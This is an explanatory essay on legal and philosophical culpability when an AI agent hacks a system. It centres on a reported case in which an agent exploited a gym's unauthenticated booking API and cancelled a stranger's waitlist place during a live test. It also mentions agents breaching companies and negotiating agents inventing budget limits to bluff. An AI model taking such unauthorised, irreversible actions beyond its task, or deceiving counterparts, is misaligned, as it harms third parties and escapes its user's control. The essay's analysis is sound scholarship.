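# Can an AI agent that hacks a website intend a crime, and who is culpable?

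## A gym booking that became a break-in, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. In 2026, agents broke into websites and company systems that no human had told them to attack. When a person breaks into a computer system, a court considers what they did and what they had in mind. People dispute whether an agent has anything in mind at all, and the answer may affect the culpability of the people who built it, set it running or gave it its task.

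In Melbourne in April 2026, a man named Andrew used OpenClaw to try to book places in pilates classes that were often full. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's accounts and takes instructions through chat apps. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which reprints a BBC report, his copy ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He wrote to it through WhatsApp and had already used it for his email, his calendar and restaurant bookings. ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster, first reported the case on 10 August.

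Andrew first asked the agent to book classes. The agent read the gym website's code and found that it could reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed. It could book months ahead according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, or several weeks ahead according to *An AI Hacked Into a Gym to Secure a Spot* (Dellinger, 2026). Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the booking system's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, would cancel any customer's reservation without checking who sent the request. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," the agent wrote. Andrew had asked only whether he could be moved up, but the test cancelled that person's reservation and moved him to third.

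Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back in the class, but the system returned an error and the place was gone. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* quotes the agent's apology for not having used "a dry-run approach rather than a live call", meaning a simulation instead of a real request. Andrew then had the agent report the flaw to the supplier of the booking software.

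All of this rests on Andrew's own report. He works for a company that sells AI products, which Dellinger and many readers have cited as a reason to doubt the story, since an account of an agent hacking by accident also advertises how capable agents are. He has deleted his blog post about the episode and declined to speak to the BBC. A day after the broadcast, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, issued a notice that treated the cancellation as "specification gaming", a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user wanted (ASD, 2026). The agency took its facts from ABC, so its notice does not independently confirm Andrew's account.

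These doubts would matter a lot if the gym case had to prove that agents do such things, but the company break-ins of July 2026 are better evidence for that. For example, *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during testing. The gym case is useful here because it is short, nobody was hurt, and it includes every party who might be to blame.

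### Who stands behind an agent

A language model produces only text, so agent software has to act on that text. The software sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model writes a step, such as a request to the gym's server. The software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next step. This loop repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user. Andrew typed a few lines, and the loop produced everything between those lines and the replies, including the choice to try the cancellation on a real customer. Axios found the same division of labour across dozens of breaches: "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means".

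The loop depends on people in four roles. The model developer, here Anthropic, trains the language model and determines, as far as training can, what it will refuse to do. The author of the agent software decides which tools a model can use and which steps need a human's approval. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, though many others contribute to it. The deployer sets an agent running with access to real systems, and the user gives it the task. Andrew was both, since OpenClaw runs on the user's own device (Willison, 2026). In a business, the firm often deploys the agent and an employee or customer types the request. According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, when OpenClaw cannot do something, access to better tools often solves the problem, so the deployer who grants that access also determines much of what the agent can do.

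The gym and its software supplier had no part in making or running the agent, but the unprotected reservations were theirs. The Next Web lists the gym among those who might be to blame, along with the user, OpenClaw's developers and the company whose model the agent used for reasoning.

Each of these parties can point to another as responsible. Steinberger told Information Age that the same thing could happen with "any harness", meaning any agent software, and that the newest models from the leading laboratories would usually reject such behaviour. That shifts attention to the model. Months earlier, in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), he had described OpenClaw as a project for tech-savvy people who understand the risks, which shifts attention to the user. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, pointed to OpenClaw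 itself, telling Information Age that it gives a model tools, browsing and multi-step planning "without strong guardrails". Andrew says he did not intend to cancel anyone's place.

### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Criminal lawyers divide most offences into two parts. The *actus reus*, Latin for "guilty act", is the conduct that an offence forbids, together with any result it forbids. The *mens rea*, or "guilty mind", is the state of mind that the offence requires. Prosecutors must normally prove both. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for legal practitioners, gives the reason: punishment can take away people's liberty, so societies mostly reserve it for those who did the forbidden thing deliberately rather than by accident. A diner who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's umbrella, thinking it is her own, has taken someone else's property but is not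 a thief.

In the gym case, the outward part is easy to identify. A request went to the booking system, and a stranger lost a place. The state of mind is much harder to identify, and the everyday word "intention" doesn't cover every case, because people can be at fault for a harm without intending it. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US states to adapt, sorts these states of mind into four levels, from most to least culpable. Its drafters wanted legislatures to give up older terms such as "maliciously" and "wickedly". Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that those terms had no fixed meaning.

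| Level | The person's attitude to the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Has the conscious aim of bringing it about | A woman waters her balcony plants in order to soak the neighbour's washing below |
| Knowledge | Does not aim at it, but is practically certain that it will follow | She waters because the plants are dry, and can see that the overflow will land on the washing |
| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and goes ahead | She thinks there may well be washing out below, and waters without looking |
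| Negligence | Is unaware of such a risk, but ought to have been aware of it | The washing never crosses her mind, though it hangs there every Monday |

Only the woman in the first row wants the washing wet, but the law often treats the woman in the second row much the same. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on threatening messages, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the law does not often distinguish knowledge from purpose. Someone who is sure of the harm and goes ahead anyway is commonly as guilty as someone who desires it. Recklessness is less serious, but the same opinion still treats it as morally culpable because it involves a "deliberate decision to endanger another".

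Recklessness differs from negligence in that the reckless woman has thought of the washing, while the negligent one is at fault for not thinking of it. The upper three levels can therefore apply only to something that can want, expect or suspect things, which makes them awkward to apply to software. Negligence requires no such thought at the time, but it does presuppose someone from whom other people can reasonably expect care.

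Under the *Model Penal Code*, a prosecutor must establish the required level of culpability for each material element of an offence, and a person may meet it for one element but not another. Hacking offences typically combine the use of a computer system with a lack of authorisation, meaning permission from whoever controls the system to use it in that way. Suppose that two people deliberately log in to a company's server. One knows that he has no permission, while the other left the company last week and honestly believes that her access runs to the end of the month. Both use the server on purpose, but they differ in what they believe about authorisation, and the lack of authorisation is the element that makes a login an offence.

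Authorisation in this sense is also different from a technical check. If a server doesn't check who is cancelling a reservation, that doesn't give everyone permission to cancel it, just as an unlocked door is not an invitation. The agent told Andrew that the API had "zero authorisations checks". That doesn't show whether the agent took the missing checks for permission, knew it had no permission, or had no view on the matter.

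### Cause, culpability and liability

An engineering director at the security company Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal was "the trigger", the AI's autonomy "the accelerant", and the gym's broken authorisation "the vulnerability". All three can fairly be called causes, since the stranger would have kept the place if any had been absent. The stranger's decision to join the waiting list was also a cause, because otherwise there would have been no place to lose, but nobody would blame the stranger. Causing a harm is therefore not enough for culpability, which means deserving blame for it and depends largely on what a person wanted, knew or ought to have noticed.

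*People v. Knoller*, a Californian case that Just Security recounts, shows that a person can be culpable for a killing she neither carried out nor wanted. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs, which killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. No court would call a dog guilty, and Knoller had not wanted anyone to die. But she had received repeated warnings, and there had been about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other animals. She admitted that she lacked the strength to hold them, and she kept walking them through the building without muzzles. A jury convicted her on every charge, including second-degree murder. On appeal, California's Supreme Court held that the malice required for the murder charge was an awareness of endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less".

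It is hard to prove that a company was aware of a risk. Just Security compares Knoller with Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide, after a fire in a Ford Pinto's fuel tank killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and disregarded the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. In both cases, something that could not be guilty caused the harm, and the argument was about what people had known beforehand and what they had done about it.

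The third term, liability, means being answerable in law, through punishment or paying compensation. It usually follows culpability, but legislatures can impose it without culpability. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires one of the four levels for every felony and misdemeanour, but a person can be guilty of a "violation", a minor offence, without any of them. Australia may do something similar for AI on a larger scale. The lawyer Avinash Singh, whom Taylor interviewed in November for *Humans or robots?* (2026), says no Australian criminal offence covers harm that an AI system causes without human intent or negligence. According to him, the government's planned reforms would fill the gap with a "failure to prevent" offence. A company could then face a criminal charge over an agent's conduct even if nobody in the company had meant any harm.

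A common reply to the gym case is that software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. "Only a legal person can be liable at law," the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC, in a remark that The Next Web repeats. This rules out suing or prosecuting Andrew's agent, but it does not settle whether the agent intended anything. A four-year-old, for example, can take a biscuit on purpose even though no court will try the child.

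### Three questions in one

Whether an agent that hacks a website can intend a crime involves several questions. One, which concerns only the act, is whether the agent cancelled the stranger's reservation in order to move Andrew up the list. The cancellation may instead have been part of a test, as the agent said in its message, and Andrew's move up the list a welcome side effect. Or it may be a mistake to describe a language model's output in terms of ends and means at all.

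Even if the agent intended the cancellation, it did not necessarily intend a crime. The former employee who logs in a week after their permission ended intends to log in but does not intend to intrude. Likewise, an agent could intend to remove a name from a list without recognizing that the gym would forbid it, or it could recognize this and do it anyway.

The remaining question is whether either answer changes what the humans deserve. *Knoller* gives some reason to think that blaming the agent need not reduce the blame on Andrew, Steinberger or Anthropic. The defendant's dogs were aggressive in whatever way dogs can be, and this did not excuse her, because she knew about it. An agent's aims might likewise count against the people who had reason to expect them, and in favour of someone who had no such reason and asked only whether it was possible to move up a list.

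## Intending an act, foreseeing it, and intending a crime

Suppose Andrew had given the job to a human assistant, and she had done what the agent did and reported it to him in the same words. She has a mind, so we can ask what she intended without first settling whether software can intend anything.

Her message supports two readings of what she intended. The security researcher Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes it from ABC's report: the cancellation "actually went through", and Andrew had "moved from #4 to #3 already". People write "actually" when they were unsure that something would work, which fits a test. "Already" fits someone who was trying to move Andrew up the list. Philosophers disagree about what would make one reading true rather than the other.

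### Reasons, causes and plans

The philosopher Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If a woman knocks a cup off the table because a noise startled her, her answer to "Why?" gives a cause rather than a reason, so she did not knock it off intentionally. The question also does not apply if she replies that she did not know she was doing it. Someone who doodles in a meeting for no particular reason still doodles intentionally, because "for no particular reason" is an acceptable answer to the question.

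People often know what they are doing under one description but not under another. In Anscombe's example, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a man saws a plank that belongs to Smith. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. He is then doing one thing, which is intentional only under the description "sawing a plank". The assistant's act also has several descriptions, including "sending a request" and "taking away a stranger's place". Since her message mentions "other people's reservations", she cannot claim that she didn't know the second description applied.

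Repeating the question "Why?" puts the descriptions in order. Anscombe imagined a man who moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills it in order to poison the people inside. Each description gives the intention behind the one before. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on her book, adds that the man would reason in the opposite direction, from the end to the means. The assistant sends a request in order to cancel a reservation, but it may cancel the reservation either to move Andrew up or to find out whether such cancellations work.

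By Anscombe's test, someone who does one thing so that another will happen cannot be indifferent to learning that it won't. Suppose the assistant had learned that the gym fills free places by lottery, so that a shorter list would not help Andrew. If she would have cancelled the booking anyway, she was not doing it to help him.

She may have had both reasons, however, and a person can have a reason without acting on it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson based a rival account on this point in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) compares it with Anscombe's. On his view, a reason is a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards a kind of action, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. The person acts for that reason only if the attitude and the belief cause the action. If the assistant wanted to help Andrew and was also curious about the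 flaw, her intention depends on which of the two caused her to act.

Davidson later saw that a desire and a belief can cause what someone does without making it intentional. He described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would free him of it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that he loses his grip. They cause him to drop the man, but he does not do it intentionally. For an action to be intentional, a desire and a belief have to cause it in the right way, and philosophers have never agreed on what that way is.

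Davidson's early account also left out intentions that a person hasn't yet acted on, such as a plan to review a book one hasn't opened. Bratman (1984) started from these intentions in *Two Faces of Intention* and argued that an intention is a distinct state of mind rather than a bundle of desires and beliefs. It is typically part of a plan, which settles what to do, sometimes between equally attractive options. A plan also guides later reasoning. Someone who has settled on a Sunday flight has to work out how to reach the airport, and turns down an invitation to Sunday lunch. Desires don't exclude one another in this way. Bratman could want to play basketball and finish his paper on the same day, knowing that he couldn't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

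On Bratman's account, what the assistant did next is relevant to what she intended. According to the ABC report that Schneier quotes, Andrew had asked whether it was possible to move him to the top of the list. After the cancellation, two people were still ahead of him. An assistant who had decided to get him to the top would have had to deal with those two, and the same request would have removed them. She stopped and wrote to Andrew instead. This is some evidence that she had no such plan, although she may only have paused to ask whether he wanted her to continue.

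### Means, side effects and the stranger's loss

People often foresee results that they do not intend. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a discussion of two imaginary pilots. Terror Bomber bombs a school to weaken the enemy by killing the children. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will kill the children in the school next door. Both bombings kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths, because they are his means of weakening the enemy, whereas for Strategic Bomber they are a side effect.

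In his later work, Bratman used plans to explain how the two pilots differ in practice. Suppose each considers moving some troops, which would prompt the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject this because it would wreck his plan. Strategic Bomber can move the troops and still bomb the plant.

In the gym case, the corresponding question is whether the assistant needed the cancellation to succeed. If she was trying to move Andrew up, she needed it to succeed, and so she intended it. Her doubts about whether it would work make no difference. Bratman gives the example of a skilled video game player who aims at a difficult target, doubts that he will hit it, and still hits it intentionally.

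If she was only running a test, she did not need the cancellation to succeed, because a refusal would have answered her question equally well. In that case, she intended to make the attempt, and the stranger's lost booking was a risk she took. That helps her case but doesn't make her innocent. She had read the code, and the surer she was that the request would go through, the less there was to test. She could not reverse the cancellation, and she doesn't seem to have found out beforehand whether she could.

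In legal terms, a person obliquely intends a result if she is virtually certain that it will follow from her act but does not aim at it. A woman who waters her plants knowing that the overflow will land on the washing obliquely intends the washing to get wet. As Bratman notes, Jeremy Bentham distinguished "directly" intentional consequences from those that are only "obliquely" so. The leading English case is *R v Woollin* (1998), in which a man threw his baby son against a hard surface in a temper and killed him. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict him of murder if he realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. It held that jurors could infer intention from foresight only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further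 by including foresight in the definition of intention. Under the Code, a person intends a result if he or she means to bring it about or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Philosophers are more divided. In one version of Anscombe's pump example, the man knows that the water is poisoned but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She held that an answer of this kind does not make the poisoning intentional. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that the man in a similar case does poison the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm. Bratman's theory allows for this. He argued that people must intend something to act intentionally, but need not intend everything they intentionally do. Judgments about responsibility can then influence which actions count as intentional without distorting the account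 of what was in the person's mind.

Another difficulty is that people can describe what they intend so narrowly that they leave out the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In Philippa Foot's 1967 example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising behind him, and the explorers trapped inside blow him out with dynamite. They say that they intended only to clear the exit and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought this ridiculous, because the death is too close to what they meant to do. But it is hard to say how close is too close. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that even Terror Bomber needs the children only to seem dead until the war is over.

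The assistant could reasonably say that she cancelled the booking without intending the stranger to miss the class, but it is much less convincing to say that she didn't intend the stranger to lose the place on the waiting list. She might say that she needed only to remove an entry from a list, and that she would have been glad if the gym had found the stranger a place in the class some other way. The stranger was first on the waiting list and might never have got in, so missing the class was a possible consequence and no part of her purpose. But a place on a waiting list is only an entry in the booking system. Deleting the entry and taking the place away are the same event under two descriptions, so someone who understands waiting lists cannot intend the first and treat the second as a by-product.

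In 1989, Warren Quinn proposed getting round the problem by asking whether someone deliberately involves another person in something because involving them is useful. On this approach, it matters less whether the assistant was moving Andrew up or trying out the system, because in either case she used the stranger's booking for her own purpose without the stranger's agreement.

### What a hacking offence requires

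The basic hacking offences don't depend on any of this, because they concern access to a computer, not the harm that follows. In the United States, section 1030(a)(2) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The person must intend the access, but it is less clear whether they must also know that they lack authorisation, since "intentionally" might apply only to the access.

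There are good reasons to think that the intent requirement covers both the access and its lack of authorisation. When Congress changed the required state of mind from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, the Senate committee said it wanted to spare people who stumble into someone else's files by mistake. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge anyone with unauthorised access unless the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

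Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is more explicit. A person commits the offence if they act in a way that "causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access" to a program or data, the access is unauthorised, and they know at the time that it is. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code likewise requires that the person intend to access or modify data and know that the access or modification is unauthorised.

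| Offence | Must the person intend the access? | Must the person know that it is unauthorised? | Must the person know that it is a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 1030(a)(2) | Yes | Probably, though the wording is ambiguous | No |
| UK, section 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, section 478.1 | Yes, or the modification | Yes | No |

Cancelling a reservation modifies data, which the Australian offence covers, and the UK Act defines access to include altering or erasing data. The American offence requires the person to obtain information, so cancellation alone fits better under the American statute's separate provisions on damage, which cover impairing the integrity or availability of data.

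Those provisions have mental elements of their own. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point out that under section 1030(a)(5)(B) someone who intentionally gains unauthorised access need only cause the damage recklessly. (They add that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.) The UK and Australia also have more serious offences for people who knowingly act without authorisation and are reckless about impairing data. An assistant who knew she had no permission could therefore be guilty even if she only risked causing the stranger's loss, and the court would not need to solve the problem of closeness.

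### Not knowing the law and not knowing the facts

A person can commit any of these offences without knowing that it exists. Ignorance of the criminal law is generally no defence, and courts have applied this rule in harsh cases. In 1800 English judges upheld the conviction of Richard Bailey, a ship's captain, for an offence that Parliament had created while he was at sea, even though he could not have known about it. The Crown pardoned him. The Australian Criminal Code contains the same rule for ignorance of an Act of Parliament, with a few exceptions.

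Legislatures can make knowledge of the law a requirement for guilt. American tax crimes require a person to act "willfully", and in *Cheek v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court held that someone who sincerely misunderstands their duty to pay does not act willfully, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. The hacking offences have no such requirement.

A mistake about the facts, by contrast, can remove the state of mind that the offence requires. The former employee who wrongly thinks she is still allowed access lacks the knowledge that the UK and Australian offences require. Her belief need not be reasonable, although a jury is less likely to accept that she held a strange one.

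It can be hard to tell which kind of mistake someone has made, because permission often depends on contracts and property rights. In *R v Smith* (1974), David Smith had installed wiring, panels and floorboards in his rented flat, and he tore some of them out when he left. They had legally become the landlord's property, but Smith thought they were still his. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for criminal damage because his mistake about property law meant that he did not intend to damage anything belonging to someone else. The assistant would be in a similar position if she misread the gym's terms and thought they let any member cancel any booking, but she would have no defence if she knew they didn't and merely assumed that breaking a gym's rules could not be a crime.

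The missing security check is not permission, so it matters mainly as evidence of what she believed. Under the UK Act, access is unauthorised if the person neither controls such access nor has the consent of someone who does. The House of Lords decided a related case in 1999. An American Express employee could open any customer's account on her computer but had permission to open only those assigned to her, and she passed details of other accounts to people who used them for fraud. The Lords held that her access to those accounts was unauthorised, even though the system allowed it.

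American law is less settled. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person either has authorisation to access a computer or does not, but it left open whether only technical barriers can limit that authorisation or whether contracts and policies can too. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that copying profiles viewable without a password is probably not access without authorisation.

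The closest American parallel to the gym's flaw is a 2010 flaw in an AT&T server, which gave out an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the right serial number. A jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer over the collection of about 114,000 addresses. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so the court never ruled on whether the access was unauthorised.

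The missing check could matter for another reason in Australia, where section 478.1 protects only "restricted data", meaning data behind an access control system. If members must log in to reach the bookings, that is a control of a kind, but a defence lawyer could argue that nothing restricted the cancellations.

Even where the law is uncertain, there is a sensible distinction between reading a public web page and deleting another customer's gym booking. Someone who publishes a web page normally wants strangers to read it, so the lack of a password is good evidence of permission. No gym wants its customers to delete one another's bookings, as anyone would know. An assistant who said she took the missing check for permission would have to explain why she thought the gym meant to allow this.

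### Two senses of intending a crime

"She intended a crime" can mean two things. In the weak sense, she intended an act that is in fact criminal, whether or not she believed it was. In the strong sense, she intended it as a wrong, meaning that she understood she was wronging someone, or breaking a rule she had good reason to obey, and chose to do it anyway. She need not have done it because it was wrong, as a vandal might. Burglars usually act for the money, but they know it belongs to someone else.

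The gap between the two senses depends on the offence. Some offences do not require the person to know the fact that makes the act criminal. If selling alcohol to a minor is one of them, a shopkeeper who sells wine to an adult-looking seventeen-year-old intends a crime in the weak sense while believing that nothing is wrong. The gap is smaller for hacking offences, because the person normally has to know that the access is unauthorised. Anyone who intends such a crime even in the weak sense therefore knows that the owner has not agreed, but may not think the access is wrong. An employee who opens files she knows are off limits in order to expose a fraud, and thinks she is doing her duty, intends a crime only in the weak sense.

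If the assistant was trying to move Andrew up and knew that the gym would not allow it, she intended a crime in the weak sense, assuming the cancellation falls under one of the offences. Her words "Zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations" would help a prosecutor, because they seem to describe a fault, and someone who recognises a fault presumably knows what the system should have prevented. The test reading would not help her here, because the access offences require her to intend the access, and she sent a request to alter another customer's booking whether or not she cared about the outcome.

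Her best defence would be that she never thought about whether she had permission, as people absorbed in a technical puzzle sometimes don't. That would be careless, but the UK and Australian access offences require her to know that she lacked permission. Without that knowledge she would have committed no crime, and so could not have intended one in either sense. A jury would have to decide whether to believe her. If she suspected that she lacked permission and chose not to find out, however, an English court could treat her as if she knew.

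There is less evidence for the strong sense. She told Andrew at once which booking she had cancelled and how, and people who think they are wronging someone tend to be less open about it. But Andrew stood to gain, and she may have expected him to be pleased. The evidence would be stronger if she had hidden the cancellation from the gym, or had written beforehand that the stranger would object and that she was going ahead anyway. The published messages don't show her doing either.

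## Whether an AI agent can have intentions

A human assistant has a mind, so we only had to ask what she intended. With the AI agent, we first have to ask whether it can intend anything. Philosophers give different answers because they disagree about what it takes for anyone, human or not, to have an intention.

### Predicting an agent from its aims

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it is rational and has them. He called this way of predicting the "intentional stance". For example, nobody could work out a chess program's next move from the electrical states of its chips, but a player who assumes that the program wants to win will expect it to take an undefended bishop. For Dennett, being predictable in this way is enough. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes his view that such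 a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

The best argument for this view is that we understand one another in the same way. If a colleague tries the window, finds it locked and goes to look for a key, we conclude, without examining her brain, that she wants it open. The agent behaved similarly. It found the flaw in the booking system, used it and told Andrew his new position. Someone who assumed that it was trying to get him into the class could have predicted most of this, though perhaps not that it would experiment on a real customer.

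In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well such predictions work for language models. They used three kinds of problem: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They asked a model 16 questions about each of 500 cases of each kind. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

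This is good evidence that capable models act as if they had fairly stable beliefs. It is weaker evidence about aims, because many of the questions specified what the model should achieve. Smolin and Wilder also leave open whether being predictable in this way is all there is to having a belief.

Critics object that Dennett's test is too easy to pass. We could predict a thermometer's reading by supposing that it believes the room is warm and wants to tell us. Dennett replies that a system has beliefs only if assuming them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermometer fails because we can predict its reading from how mercury expands. Andrew's agent passes for now, because nobody can predict from the billions of numbers inside a language model that it will cancel a gym booking. But then whether the agent has intentions seems to depend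 on how much engineers know, and it would be odd if its aims disappeared once engineers learned to read those numbers.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a language model has no beliefs or preferences because digital electronics is a complete account of what happens inside the computer. But the same reasoning would imply that people have no beliefs, since a complete account of a brain would mention only cells and chemistry. Anyone who thinks brains have beliefs and computers don't needs to explain the difference.

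### Inner states that work like plans

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. On this view, an agent has an intention if something inside it functions as a plan, which in Bratman's account means that it settles what to do and guides later reasoning.

Animals give some support to the idea that very different bodies can produce intentions. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) mentions New Caledonian crows, which make hooks to pull grubs out of trees, can bend wire into hooks in a laboratory, and plan for the future use of a tool. Octopuses also use tools, and their nervous systems evolved separately from ours.

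Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply functionalist reasoning to agents built on language models. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each inhabitant had a written backstory and a file of memories, and the software passed the important memories to a language model, which wrote a plan for the next day. One inhabitant's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the others, asked what they would like to do, and added their suggestions to the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the stored sentence stating this goal, which shaped the series of actions, is the best candidate for the agent's desire, just as a stored statement about the town is the best candidate for a belief.

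Andrew's agent was similar in the relevant respect. Before each step, the model read a text containing his request and the results of earlier steps. If his request led the model to choose steps that helped fulfil it and to drop those that failed, something in the system was working as a plan. Unlike Dennett's view, functionalism also suggests a way to check this. An engineer can delete the sentence that states the goal and see whether the behaviour changes.

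An AI agent may not follow the plan it writes, just as a person can write "go running" in a diary and never go. The agent's text could state one aim while internal computations that don't appear in the text determine its next step. Under functionalism, a written plan therefore counts as an intention only if it guides what the agent does, and whether it does so in a particular agent is an empirical question.

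Some philosophers also think that such a system lacks conscious experience, which they consider essential to belief or desire. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something includes a tendency to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding out that it is false. On his view, a system with the right behaviour but no experiences would be a borderline believer. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened, so a system without feelings would not want anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could learn what aliens believed and wanted while still unsure whether they were conscious. They also argue that someone could act purely from duty without taking pleasure in it.

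### Borrowed meaning

According to *The Phantom Agent*, a law article by Gervais and Nay (2026), the philosopher John Searle thought that a computer's states have at most "derived intentionality". "Intentionality" means being about something, and it is derived when it comes from people's use, as a shopping list is about milk only because a shopper uses it that way. Andrew could tell whose booking the agent meant by "the person in waitlist position #1", but on Searle's view the phrase was about that stranger only because people gave the words their meaning. If nothing in the agent was about the stranger in its own right, the agent could not have meant to take away the stranger's place.

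One reply uses Ruth Millikan's theory that words get their meaning from the job they do in connecting speakers to the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the philosopher Grindrod applies this theory to language models. He argues that the models produce words by using a mapping between their internal states and things outside them, so the words are about those things. But the paper points out that this doesn't show that a model uses the mapping intentionally, and it finds no strong evidence that language models genuinely have intentionality or agency.

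A second reply is that an agent may make its own choices even if the meanings of its words come from people. A new employee may get all her jargon and tasks from her firm and still be the one who decides to shred a file. Similarly, nobody told Andrew's agent to cancel a stranger's reservation. Searle could answer that the employee has a mind and the agent does not, but whether the agent has anything like a mind is the point in dispute.

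### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has warned against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to describe language models. He and others suggest that a model in conversation plays a character. Training teaches it to continue a text as the speaker in that text would, so it can sound like a careful pharmacist in one chat and a pirate in another. On this view, the apology Andrew received is what a contrite assistant would write and is no evidence that the model regretted anything.

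The role-play view explains well why a few words of instruction can change a model's apparent aims, but it is less helpful once the model has tools. An actor playing a pickpocket who really takes a spectator's wallet has still taken it, even though he was playing a part. Similarly, the agent sent its request to a real server and removed a real reservation. If the character was trying to move Andrew up the list, then for practical purposes the system playing that character was too.

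The view raises the question of whose intention it was. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the underlying model, a single running copy of it with its own conversation, and the persona that the copy adopts. In one experiment, they let a model reason for a while, split it into several copies and compared the beliefs they inferred for each. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so it is sometimes useful to ascribe them to a single copy. In the gym case, Claude Opus 4.6 was also running in many unrelated conversations, so if anything intended to move Andrew up, it was the copy in his chat or the character it was playing.

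### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay think lawyers can avoid most of this dispute. They describe legal intent as "a normative tool for allocating responsibility" and point out that courts often ascribe it without examining anyone's actual state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew and intended.

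Gervais and Nay use "artificial intentionality" to mean behaviour that is organised and goal-directed enough for the law to treat it as intentional for a particular purpose. They do not mean consciousness, subjective experience or moral agency, and they don't think artificial intentionality makes an AI system a legal person. A court might therefore treat an agent's conduct as intentional in a contract dispute but not in a criminal trial.

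Two experiments tested whether agents behave in ways that courts take as signs of intent. In the first, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system while the test environment produced missing software, permission errors, conflicts and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. It succeeded more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the failures were mild, apparently because facing all four led it to abandon its first approach. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they invented budget limits that were not in their instructions.

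The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers supplied the goal and an agent that was only following an instruction would also stick to it. It is little help in judging whether an agent aims at intermediate results that nobody mentioned, which is the question in the gym case. The invented budget limits are more relevant, since the agents themselves chose to bluff as a means of getting a better deal.

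Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors:

- how much initiative the system shows
- whether it persists towards a goal
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

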